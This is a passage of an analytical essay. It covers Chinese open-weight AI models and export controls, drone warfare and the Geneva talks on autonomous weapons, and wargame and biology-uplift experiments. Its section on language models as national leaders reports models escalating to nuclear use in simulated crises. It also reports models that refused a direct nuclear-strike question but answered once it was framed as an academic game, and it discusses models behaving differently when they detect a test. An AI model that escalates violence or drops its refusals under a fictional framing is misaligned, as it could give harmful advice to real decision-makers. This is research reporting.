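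The lag depends on the test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made, so a single set of tests can mislead. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds a longer lag in hacking, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, also Chinese. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* that British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026 by having it attack a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times.

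Three months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent on a different hacking test, compared with 33 per cent for its predecessor. K3.1 Pro would have scored 90.5 per cent if Moonshot had not removed material about cyberattacks from its training, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

A large gap in hardware can produce a small gap in capability if training methods improve quickly. Suppose the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls tenfold each year. A company with a tenth of its rival's computing power would then match the rival's model about a year later. A company with half its rival's computing power would need about 110 days (log 2 ÷ log 10 = 0.30 years). The tenfold figure is only an illustration, but rapid improvement in training methods could let a Chinese company stay close behind if it concentrates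 its chips on one model.

Chinese companies can also learn from published research and from American models' answers. Many still train on American chips. The data company WireScreen counts 22 notable AI models built entirely in China by 2025, of which only two were trained on Chinese chips. According to Chinese financing filings, which Moonshot disputes, the company rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Its success may therefore show that banned chips still reach Chinese companies despite the controls, rather than that chips no longer matter.

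Scarce chips may limit how widely China can use AI more than they limit how good its best model can be. One copy of a strong model is enough for a small group of hackers, but a country needs many chips to run millions of AI agents.

Chinese models are now used in the United States as well. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting open-weight Chinese models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Export controls restrict what China can buy, so they do not address American companies'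 dependence on Chinese models.

### Do the controls buy time or speed up substitution?

Supporters say the controls keep China behind for some years and give the United States something to bargain with. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues for keeping them because Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. The controls have some bargaining value, but it is limited because China can also restrict exports that the United States needs. In November 2025, the United States suspended for one year a rule extending its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended new controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics.

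Critics argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers the customers they need to improve. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, says this may help Huawei and its rival Cambricon in a way that subsidies never could. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards over 70 per cent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. Nvidia's chief executive, who has a commercial interest in selling more chips, told the Senate in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that the United States is best served when the world builds AI on American technology.

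The market figures seem to support the critics, but a rising domestic share can come from falling imports. Before the controls, Nvidia had 90 per cent of China's AI computing market, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. WireScreen estimates that by 2025, 41 per cent of the AI-server chips shipped in China were Chinese. For example, if a country buys 90 foreign chips and 10 of its own, and the foreign supply falls to 45, the domestic share rises from 10 to 18 per cent even though the country still buys only 10 domestic chips.

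China's decisions suggest that it would have tried to replace foreign chips with its own even without export controls. It was subsidising chipmakers long before 2022, and when the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted the imports. Critics can reply that by then Beijing had learned from three years of controls not to rely on American suppliers. Both explanations may be true, since a government that already wanted its own chips would want them sooner after losing access to foreign ones.

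The critics have a stronger case about software. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models for everyone, Woodward and Rogoyski report. The order could work only because customers used the models on computers that Anthropic controlled. Nobody can withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro in this way, just as prosecutors could not recall PGP.

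Researchers could use the November 2026 rule to test the two views. If chips matter as much as supporters believe, Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027 and 2028, and the companies that relied most on chips rented abroad should lose the most ground. If the critics are right, the lag should stay near three months, or Huawei's output should grow much faster than Epoch AI expects. Researchers would need to know which chips were used to train each model, and companies seldom disclose this. They would also have to account for enforcement, because a steady lag would be weak evidence for the critics if smuggled chips had replaced the rented ones.

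## Military robots on the battlefield and in the Geneva talks

Export controls have not kept drones off the battlefield. President Zelensky said that Ukraine made 2.2 million in 2024, and his government planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. Vladimir Putin said that Russia's supply for 2024 was more than 1.5 million. Both leaders have reasons to exaggerate, and their totals mix small quadcopters with drones that fly hundreds of kilometres. Still, the scale fits what researchers who visit the front describe.

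Most of Ukraine's drones are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target while watching through the drone's camera. A basic one costs about $500 and is destroyed when it hits its target, so the number lost matters less than the number of hits. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, but that drones still caused 60 to 70 per cent of the damage to Russian equipment. These estimates rely heavily on Ukrainian officers' accounts.

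Zelensky said in January 2026 that video had confirmed almost 820,000 drone hits during 2025. If Ukraine used all 4.5 million of the drones it planned to buy, about one in every five or six hit a target, a slightly lower rate than Watling and Reynolds found. Ukrainian units earn points for filmed hits and exchange the points for new equipment. The scheme produces good records, but it also gives units a reason to claim the same hit twice.

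Ground robots mostly carry supplies and bring back the wounded. In April 2026 Zelensky said Ukraine's ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in three months, and that robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry. Nobody outside the Ukrainian forces has checked either claim, and the mission total does not separate water deliveries from assaults. A caption in Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes the robots as "firmly under human control".

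### How many drones choose their own targets

Jamming is the main reason for adding autonomy to drones. A drone often loses its radio link in the last few hundred metres, where it flies low and close to enemy jammers. With last-stretch guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and software keeps the drone pointed at it after the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that this raised the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Much of her evidence came from developers and soldiers who want more of the technology, so the true gain may be smaller.

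Few drones had such guidance when she wrote. About 10,000 of the drones Ukraine bought in 2024, or roughly one in 200, were AI-assisted. In 2025 the Pentagon paid the company Auterion to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits, enough for less than 1% of the drones the country planned to buy that year. Other firms sell similar modules, so the actual share of drones with guidance was higher and has probably grown since. Many units avoid jamming more simply, by trailing a fibre-optic cable behind the drone.

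A drone that follows a target its pilot has marked is not an autonomous weapon in the strict sense, because a person chose the target. There is less evidence of drones that choose their own targets. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that carries an Nvidia computer and can reportedly search for targets by itself. A computer recovered from a wreck can show what a drone was able to do, but not whether it did so. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) mentions press reports of civilian deaths in Ukraine linked to autonomous weapons.

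### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the American military used AI mainly to find targets for people to approve. It struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Guardian*. The *Guardian* gives no source for that figure, though other outlets repeat it. The newspaper also cites investigative reports that the military aimed to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour.

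The goal predates the war. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University described it in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of an American army corps that uses Maven, a targeting system whose main contractor is Palantir. With Maven, about 20 people could do targeting work that took some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people made 1,000 decisions an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision. A person would still formally be in control, but would not have time to check whether a building has changed use.

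One American strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped select targets that day. It adds that press accounts citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November.

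The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If analysts worked from old images, they could have made the same mistake without AI, and the remedy would be better data. If officers ignored a warning, the system had a human check, but the officers failed to act on it. Over-reliance on AI would be the best argument for a rule that sets how much time and information a person must have before approving a strike. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

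The Pentagon wants to put its drone work under one organisation. DefenseScoop reports that an internal memo of 30 November 2026 sets 1 October 2027 as the date for an Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating. The memo is good evidence of intent, but Congress and the armed services can still delay or reshape the plan.

### Why restricting inputs fits drones badly

A first-person-view drone needs motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a small flight computer, all of which hobbyists buy. Foreign parts kept reaching Russian weapons despite sanctions. China comes closest to controlling a chokepoint because it makes most of the world's small drone motors and batteries. It has restricted exports of some drone parts since 2023, but the Russian and Ukrainian armies still get them.

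Autonomy is even harder to keep scarce. Programs that recognise a lorry or a person in a video are free to download, and some developers have run them on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer designed for teaching. A drone that requires its pilot to confirm a target can have the same body, camera and processor as one that does not, and the maker can remove that requirement with a software update. An inspector could count every drone in a factory without learning which ones require confirmation. Drones were already in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone before armies added this software.

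### What robots do to deterrence

Cheap robots let an attacker pursue gains that would not justify risking a crewed aircraft. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases and hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and about 10 of those destroyed. Russia's nuclear arsenal did not deter the raid. Ukraine was already under full-scale attack, so Russia had little left to threaten except a nuclear strike.

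Ukraine claimed responsibility for its attack, but a covert attacker would not. In September 2025, Copenhagen airport closed for nearly four hours after reports of drones. The Danish prime minister said she could not rule out Russia. Investigators had not named an operator by the end of the year, so Denmark had nobody to retaliate against.

If two states let software return fire, each side's program could treat the other's response as a new attack, and the fighting could escalate before any officer understood what was happening. This has not yet happened, but something similar occurred in May 2010, when trading programs helped send American share prices down by about 9 per cent and back up within an hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading and cancel mistaken trades, but rival armies have no shared authority that can stop an exchange of fire.

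Removing the crew can also calm a crisis. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike that he had been told might kill 150 people, saying it would be disproportionate. Players in war games have shown similar restraint. But with no crew at risk, governments may be tempted to send drones where they would not send pilots, and rivals may be tempted to shoot at them. Such incidents may therefore become more common, though each would be less likely to start a war.

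### Thirteen years of talks

Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, at first informally and from 2017 in a group of government experts. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon. They tried to go further at the December 2021 review conference but failed. Russia, India and the United States were among those that doubted the need for a treaty, and the United States had argued that the weapons could bring benefits such as precision, according to Cyprus Mail (2021).

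In 2023 the convention's parties told the experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts that the Dutch chair revised a draft from session to session, and that in September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiating from. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, reports that the convention's annual meeting two months later lasted 31 minutes.

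The draft took up a two-tier approach that many governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) support. States would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the rest, for instance by limiting what they may attack, for how long and over how wide an area. The UN and the ICRC want the ban to cover two kinds, as Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains. One is weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict, and the other is weapons that target people. Applied to existing and possible systems, their version would work roughly like this:

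| System | What the software does | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First-person-view drone | Keeps the drone stable while a pilot steers | Outside the rules |
| Drone with last-stretch guidance | Follows a target the pilot marked | Probably outside |
| Phalanx, an American naval gun | Detects and shoots at incoming missiles | Allowed with limits |
| Harpy, an Israeli drone | Searches an area and dives at any radar it detects | Allowed with limits on area and time |
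| Drone that hunts soldiers | Picks out people and attacks them | Banned |
| Maven | Suggests targets for officers to approve | Outside |

A treaty like this would not have applied to the Minab strike if an officer approved the target. Diplomats could widen the definition to include software that advises people, but more governments would then oppose the treaty, since many armies already use such software.

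The experts adopted their final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, credits the report with describing what an autonomous weapon is, affirming that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and restricting systems that cannot comply. Russia, the United States and some others secured several cuts, and the report no longer mentions design and development, ethics, or whether a weapon should be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

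These cuts would matter because designers decide whether a weapon keeps a record of who chose its target. If the rules covered only use, a government could buy a weapon that keeps no records and later be unable to determine whether a soldier had obeyed the rules.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

On 29 October, 163 countries voted in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, to urge the convention's parties to move to negotiations. Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The vote overstates support for a treaty, because the resolution mentioned "an instrument" without requiring it to be binding. Jurist reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were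 open to a binding instrument during the Review Conference. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of starting negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties.

Several mandates for the next stage were competing when the conference opened on 16 November.

| Proposal | Task | Timetable | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiate a protocol | 25 days of talks, draft in 2027 | Binding |
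| Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair | Negotiate a protocol | 15 days a year, draft by 2028 | Binding |
| United States | Work towards voluntary norms | Five years | Non-binding |
| Russia | Continue discussions | None | Existing law is enough |
| Adopted text | "Elaborate by consensus" an instrument | 2027 and 2028 | Left open |

Russia held up the agenda on the first day. Early in the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's plan, and about a dozen states wanted the faster one. By Thursday evening, opponents had put the operative parts of the text in square brackets to mark them as not agreed. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the drafts changed through the last night. Supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and then accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday,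 the draft still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the draft contained neither.

Løvold supports a treaty and blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats quoted by the *Guardian* accused Russia of filibustering but said the American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept. Neither country would commit to binding rules. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each target. The US government's 2025 security strategy promises American dominance in autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

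Bot Mutiny reports that China was willing to accept a new protocol. But in earlier papers, China defined the weapons it would ban narrowly, as those that cannot be switched off and can evolve by themselves. No army is known to want such a weapon, so a protocol with that definition would leave China free to build almost anything.

Bot Mutiny gives conflicting accounts of the European positions. It first includes European and NATO states among those willing to accept a protocol, then lists Britain, France and Germany, along with South Korea, Japan and Turkey, among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. A government can hold both positions by favouring a voluntary text while promising not to block a treaty. Ukraine, which uses more of these weapons than almost anyone else, was also willing to accept a protocol.

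The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted it. The new mandate goes further than the 2023 mandate because the experts must now draft the instrument itself instead of elements for one. But any party can still block the text at the end of 2028.

### A treaty, voluntary rules or existing law

Supporters of a treaty argue that the laws of war assume a person will look at a target and judge whether an attack is lawful. When software replaces that person, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible, because the programmer did not know about the attack and the commander could not have predicted it. Supporters also think delay is risky, because a weapon is harder to ban once armies depend on it.

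Opponents of a treaty worry that some countries would not comply. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government would like everyone to show restraint but fears being the only one that does. Russia could sign a treaty and ignore it, while Dutch lawyers would make sure that Dutch forces complied. The two-tier approach would reduce this disadvantage by leaving missile defences and most weapons aimed at vehicles in service. Some disadvantage would remain, because infantry are among the most common targets in Ukraine, and a ban on targeting people would affect the drones that a defender short of soldiers might want most.

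Voluntary rules are supposed to bring in the powers that refuse a treaty, and governments can revise them quickly as the technology changes. The record so far is discouraging. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible military AI at The Hague in 2023, but China did not join the next declaration, in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The document was not binding, so legal obligation cannot be the only reason the great powers stay away.

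Russia argues that existing law is enough. That law forbids attacks on civilians and attacks expected to cause them excessive harm, and it requires commanders to take precautions. Many states have also accepted a duty to check whether each new weapon is lawful. A commander who sent out a drone that could not tell a soldier from a farmer would already be breaking the law.

This is correct, but existing law does not settle how much a person must know before letting a machine attack. One commander could approve an attack on a single tank, another on every vehicle in a district for a week, and both could claim to be in control. States have added specific rules to general law before. In 1995 the parties to the same convention banned lasers designed to blind, although the law already prohibited weapons that cause needless suffering. A rule limiting time, area and targets would likewise make the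 general law more specific, and armies could adopt it as policy while diplomats argue about its status.

### Rules on use without inspecting software

Any of these rules would have to work without access to the weapons' code, because no military is likely to show it to a rival. Investigators can learn something from a weapon's behaviour. If a drone trails no cable and keeps steering towards a moving vehicle after jamming has cut its radio link, it must be guiding itself. But investigators cannot tell from outside whether a pilot marked the vehicle a few seconds earlier.

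Some limits on autonomous weapons are much easier to verify than others. If a treaty banned autonomous attacks in towns, or required autonomous weapons to shut down after an hour, outsiders who had shown that a weapon was guiding itself could check the place and time of its strike against the rule. A ban on letting software choose human targets is harder to verify, because a drone strike on a soldier looks the same whether a person or software chose the target, and the only proof may be a record held by the attacker.

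Judging by Coe and Vaynman's model, such a ban would be weak between enemies, since a state that expects to escape detection loses little by cheating. But armies follow many of the laws of war even though there have never been inspectors on the battlefield. They do so because officers want disciplined troops, governments want allies, and each side fears that the other will respond in kind. Neither side used poison gas on Europe's battlefields in the Second World War, although both had large stocks and the Geneva Protocol provided for no inspections. Fear of retaliation probably did more than the treaty to prevent its use, and both armies could recognise a gas attack.

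Each country would mostly have to enforce rules on human control itself. A defence ministry can refuse to buy drones that keep no records, its lawyers can set limits before a mission, and the country's courts can demand the records afterwards. These checks work only if the government wants them and the press can expose it, so the rules would restrain Denmark more than Russia. Compulsory record-keeping would help investigators most after a disaster like Minab, when a government has to explain itself to its citizens and allies. It resembles the traceability that negotiators cut from the experts' report in September.

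### Are the landmine and cluster-munition treaties a fair precedent?

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention, and campaigners have done this before. In May 1996 the convention's parties agreed only to weak limits on landmines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited any willing government to return to Ottawa in 14 months to sign a full ban on anti-personnel mines, and 122 did. Norway started a similar process for cluster munitions in February 2007, and 107 states adopted the text 15 months later. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch had this kind of timetable in mind when she dismissed the five-year American proposal.

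Supporters could also use the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* calls the Assembly more flexible than the convention and notes that regional groups in Latin America and Africa have begun to call for rules. Most UN members approved the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons this way, though no nuclear-armed state has joined.

The mine ban is an encouraging precedent for drones in one respect, because it worked by reducing demand. Restricting inputs could not have controlled mines, which are cheap and easy to make from ordinary materials. The treaty's members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and most of the countries that had made mines stopped. The United States never joined, but from 2014 to 2020 its policy was to follow the treaty's main terms everywhere except Korea.

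In other ways autonomous weapons are harder to control than mines. Mines are distinct objects that a government can count and blow up, whereas a government giving up autonomous weapons might only have to change the software in drones it keeps. By the 1990s many officers also thought mines were of limited use, and photographs of injured children had made the weapons an embarrassment. But armies see autonomy as a way to overcome jamming and make up for a shortage of soldiers. Ukraine urgently needs to do both, so although it is willing to accept a protocol, it might reject one that strictly bans weapons that target people.

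The mine ban has also begun to lose members. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, completed their withdrawals between December 2025 and February 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster-munition treaty in March 2025. Russia never joined either treaty and kept its mines. The five governments had kept their promises for years despite this, but left when they came to think they might have to fight Russia.

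The precedent is therefore a fair guide to how quickly willing states can write a treaty, but it is little help in predicting whether the main military powers would obey it. A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel could still influence which weapons other countries buy and which exports banks and manufacturers will support. It would give less protection to members with a hostile neighbour outside the treaty, and those members would have the strongest reason to leave.

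## Experiments on deterrence and on the spread of know-how

In a war game, unlike in a real crisis, researchers can replace a drone with a piloted aircraft, keep everything else the same, and see whether players respond differently. To test control by scarcity, they can give some novices a source of expertise that others lack and compare what the two groups can do in a laboratory.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

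In *Wargame of Drones*, Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) asked 28 people with military experience to plan the American response after a fictional country shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft. He divided them at random into seven teams and gave each 30 minutes. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

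None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three teams that lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended a strike anyway, the chance that they would be the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35. The drone teams still worried about looking weak, so they proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and a show of force. One team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator".

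In the game, losing the crewed plane always meant four deaths, so the effect of the deaths could not be separated from the effect of the plane having a crew. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in a survey of 158 American officers, who chose among five responses ranging from no action to an air strike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot survived.

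Real governments have also reacted less to losing drones, but they have shown more restraint than the teams did after losing people. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly respond. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria, though not Turkey itself. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, the United States sent a large force to the region but did not attack. Kennedy also chose not to retaliate when a Soviet missile killed an American pilot over Cuba in 1962. Lin-Greenberg's players were drafting plans for a military commander, and presidents can reject such plans.

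Restraint after a loss may also invite more attacks. In another of Lin-Greenberg's games, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft if it was a drone.

### Hacking an enemy's nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a much larger series of games that tested a threat to deterrence. The 580 players, from students to nuclear experts, played in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state facing an equally strong neighbour. The neighbour seized a disputed region in the first crisis, and in the second it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

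The treatment concerned the computer networks through which leaders control their nuclear weapons. Some teams had an exploit that let them hack the enemy's network and prevent a launch. Some learned that the enemy had such an exploit against them. Others were in both situations or neither.

| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
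|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Every team that used nuclear weapons had an exploit. There were only about ten such teams, but if half of all the teams had an exploit and having one did not affect whether a team used nuclear weapons, the chance of this result would be about one in a thousand. Many strategists would have expected the vulnerable teams to be the dangerous ones, since a government that fears losing control of its weapons has a reason to fire first.

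The result fits the rule *p* × *C* > *G*. A team that can block the enemy's launch has less reason to fear retaliation, so *p* falls and deterrence weakens. A vulnerable team doubts that its own weapons will work, and many players said this doubt made them more cautious.

Players also trusted their exploits too much. The instructions described exploits and vulnerabilities as equally uncertain, yet in the second crisis 82 per cent of the teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92 per cent of the teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway.

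Vulnerable teams created a different danger, because some planned to let junior commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the launch, so that hackers could not prevent retaliation. Governments have done similar things. President Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him, and in the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to help its forces retaliate if its leaders were dead.

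Researchers cannot check the rates of nuclear use against history in this way, because no government has ever fired a nuclear weapon at a nuclear-armed rival. The players risked nothing, and no opponent answered their moves. The researchers also deliberately made the exploit unrealistically powerful, so 21 per cent is not a forecast. In later work, Schneider (2026) argues that the danger depends on how a state builds its network, because a highly centralised one gives an enemy more reason to escalate deliberately and a complex one makes accidents more likely.

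A specific ability to disarm a rival seems to matter more than the rival's general level of technology. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised games from early 2023 in which players with at least ten years' experience in national security received different information about how far a rival had adopted AI. The differences had no observable effect on their strategy.

### Language models as national leaders

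Researchers have also had language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, play such games. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models escalated and that, in rare cases, their arms races ended in nuclear use. Companies have replaced those models several times since. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

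In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played 14 of the 42 sides, including both sides of one game against itself. The table shows the share of those 14 in which the model reached each level.

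| Model | Nuclear signals, such as alerts | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of the games, but this is not the rate of nuclear use. The last column includes outcomes that the models did not choose, because the game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate accidents. These replacements produced both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

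GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons much more often in games with a deadline. It used them on one of the six sides it played in games without a deadline, and on all eight it played in games with one. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the story, because the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

Nuclear threats seldom worked. After any nuclear move by one side, the other de-escalated 25 per cent of the time, and after tactical use only 18 per cent. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. Real leaders have made concessions, as in 1962, when Khrushchev took his missiles out of Cuba and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American ones from Turkey.

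The game's rules may explain part of this. The models were competing for territory, every game had a winner, and one leader's profile called for taking risks. No people played the same game, so nobody knows whether they would have been calmer. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the conclusion that AI will necessarily create new routes to escalation as a sweeping interpretation of the study.

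Jensen and colleagues found far less nuclear use when they asked for one decision at a time. They put each of 9,514 prompts to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In crises that could escalate, the share of answers choosing to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, though it was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

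Some of the gap between the two studies arises because a small chance of nuclear use on each turn adds up over a game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would use nuclear weapons in about 28 per cent of such games. Payne's rates were two to three times that figure, so the competition probably mattered as well.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. A single answer is therefore poor evidence of how a model tends to behave.

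A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is in a game. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A model that will destroy a fictional country might refuse to advise a real attack, or it might fail to detect that an attack was real. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested the models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released by the autumn of 2026, and more capable models are not necessarily more restrained.

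### Why know-how has been scarce

Governments cannot recall a published scientific paper, but written instructions do not convey everything a scientist knows. Tacit knowledge is the skill they leave out, such as how to handle delicate samples or recognise that something has gone wrong. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, says it includes muscle memory and sense memory, which people pick up from a mentor in the laboratory.

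In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. No laboratory succeeded using written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built the laser.

Biological work is also difficult because living things react to small differences in handling. This may help explain why Aum Shinrikyo failed with biological weapons despite its money and trained scientists, whereas the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters was an experienced specialist. Two cases are not much evidence, and the cult may have failed for other reasons, such as poor organisation.

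The barrier may be getting lower. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has already weakened parts of it. A video can show a movement that is hard to describe in a manual, and an AI model can answer questions about an experiment that has just failed.

### Novices in the laboratory with and without AI

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI affects how well novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks working alone on tasks that modelled the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Earlier hands-on studies were rare and tended to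 be very small or short.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have made success much rarer or more than twice as common. Experts had forecast success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

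Other measures favoured AI slightly. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps. But people who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

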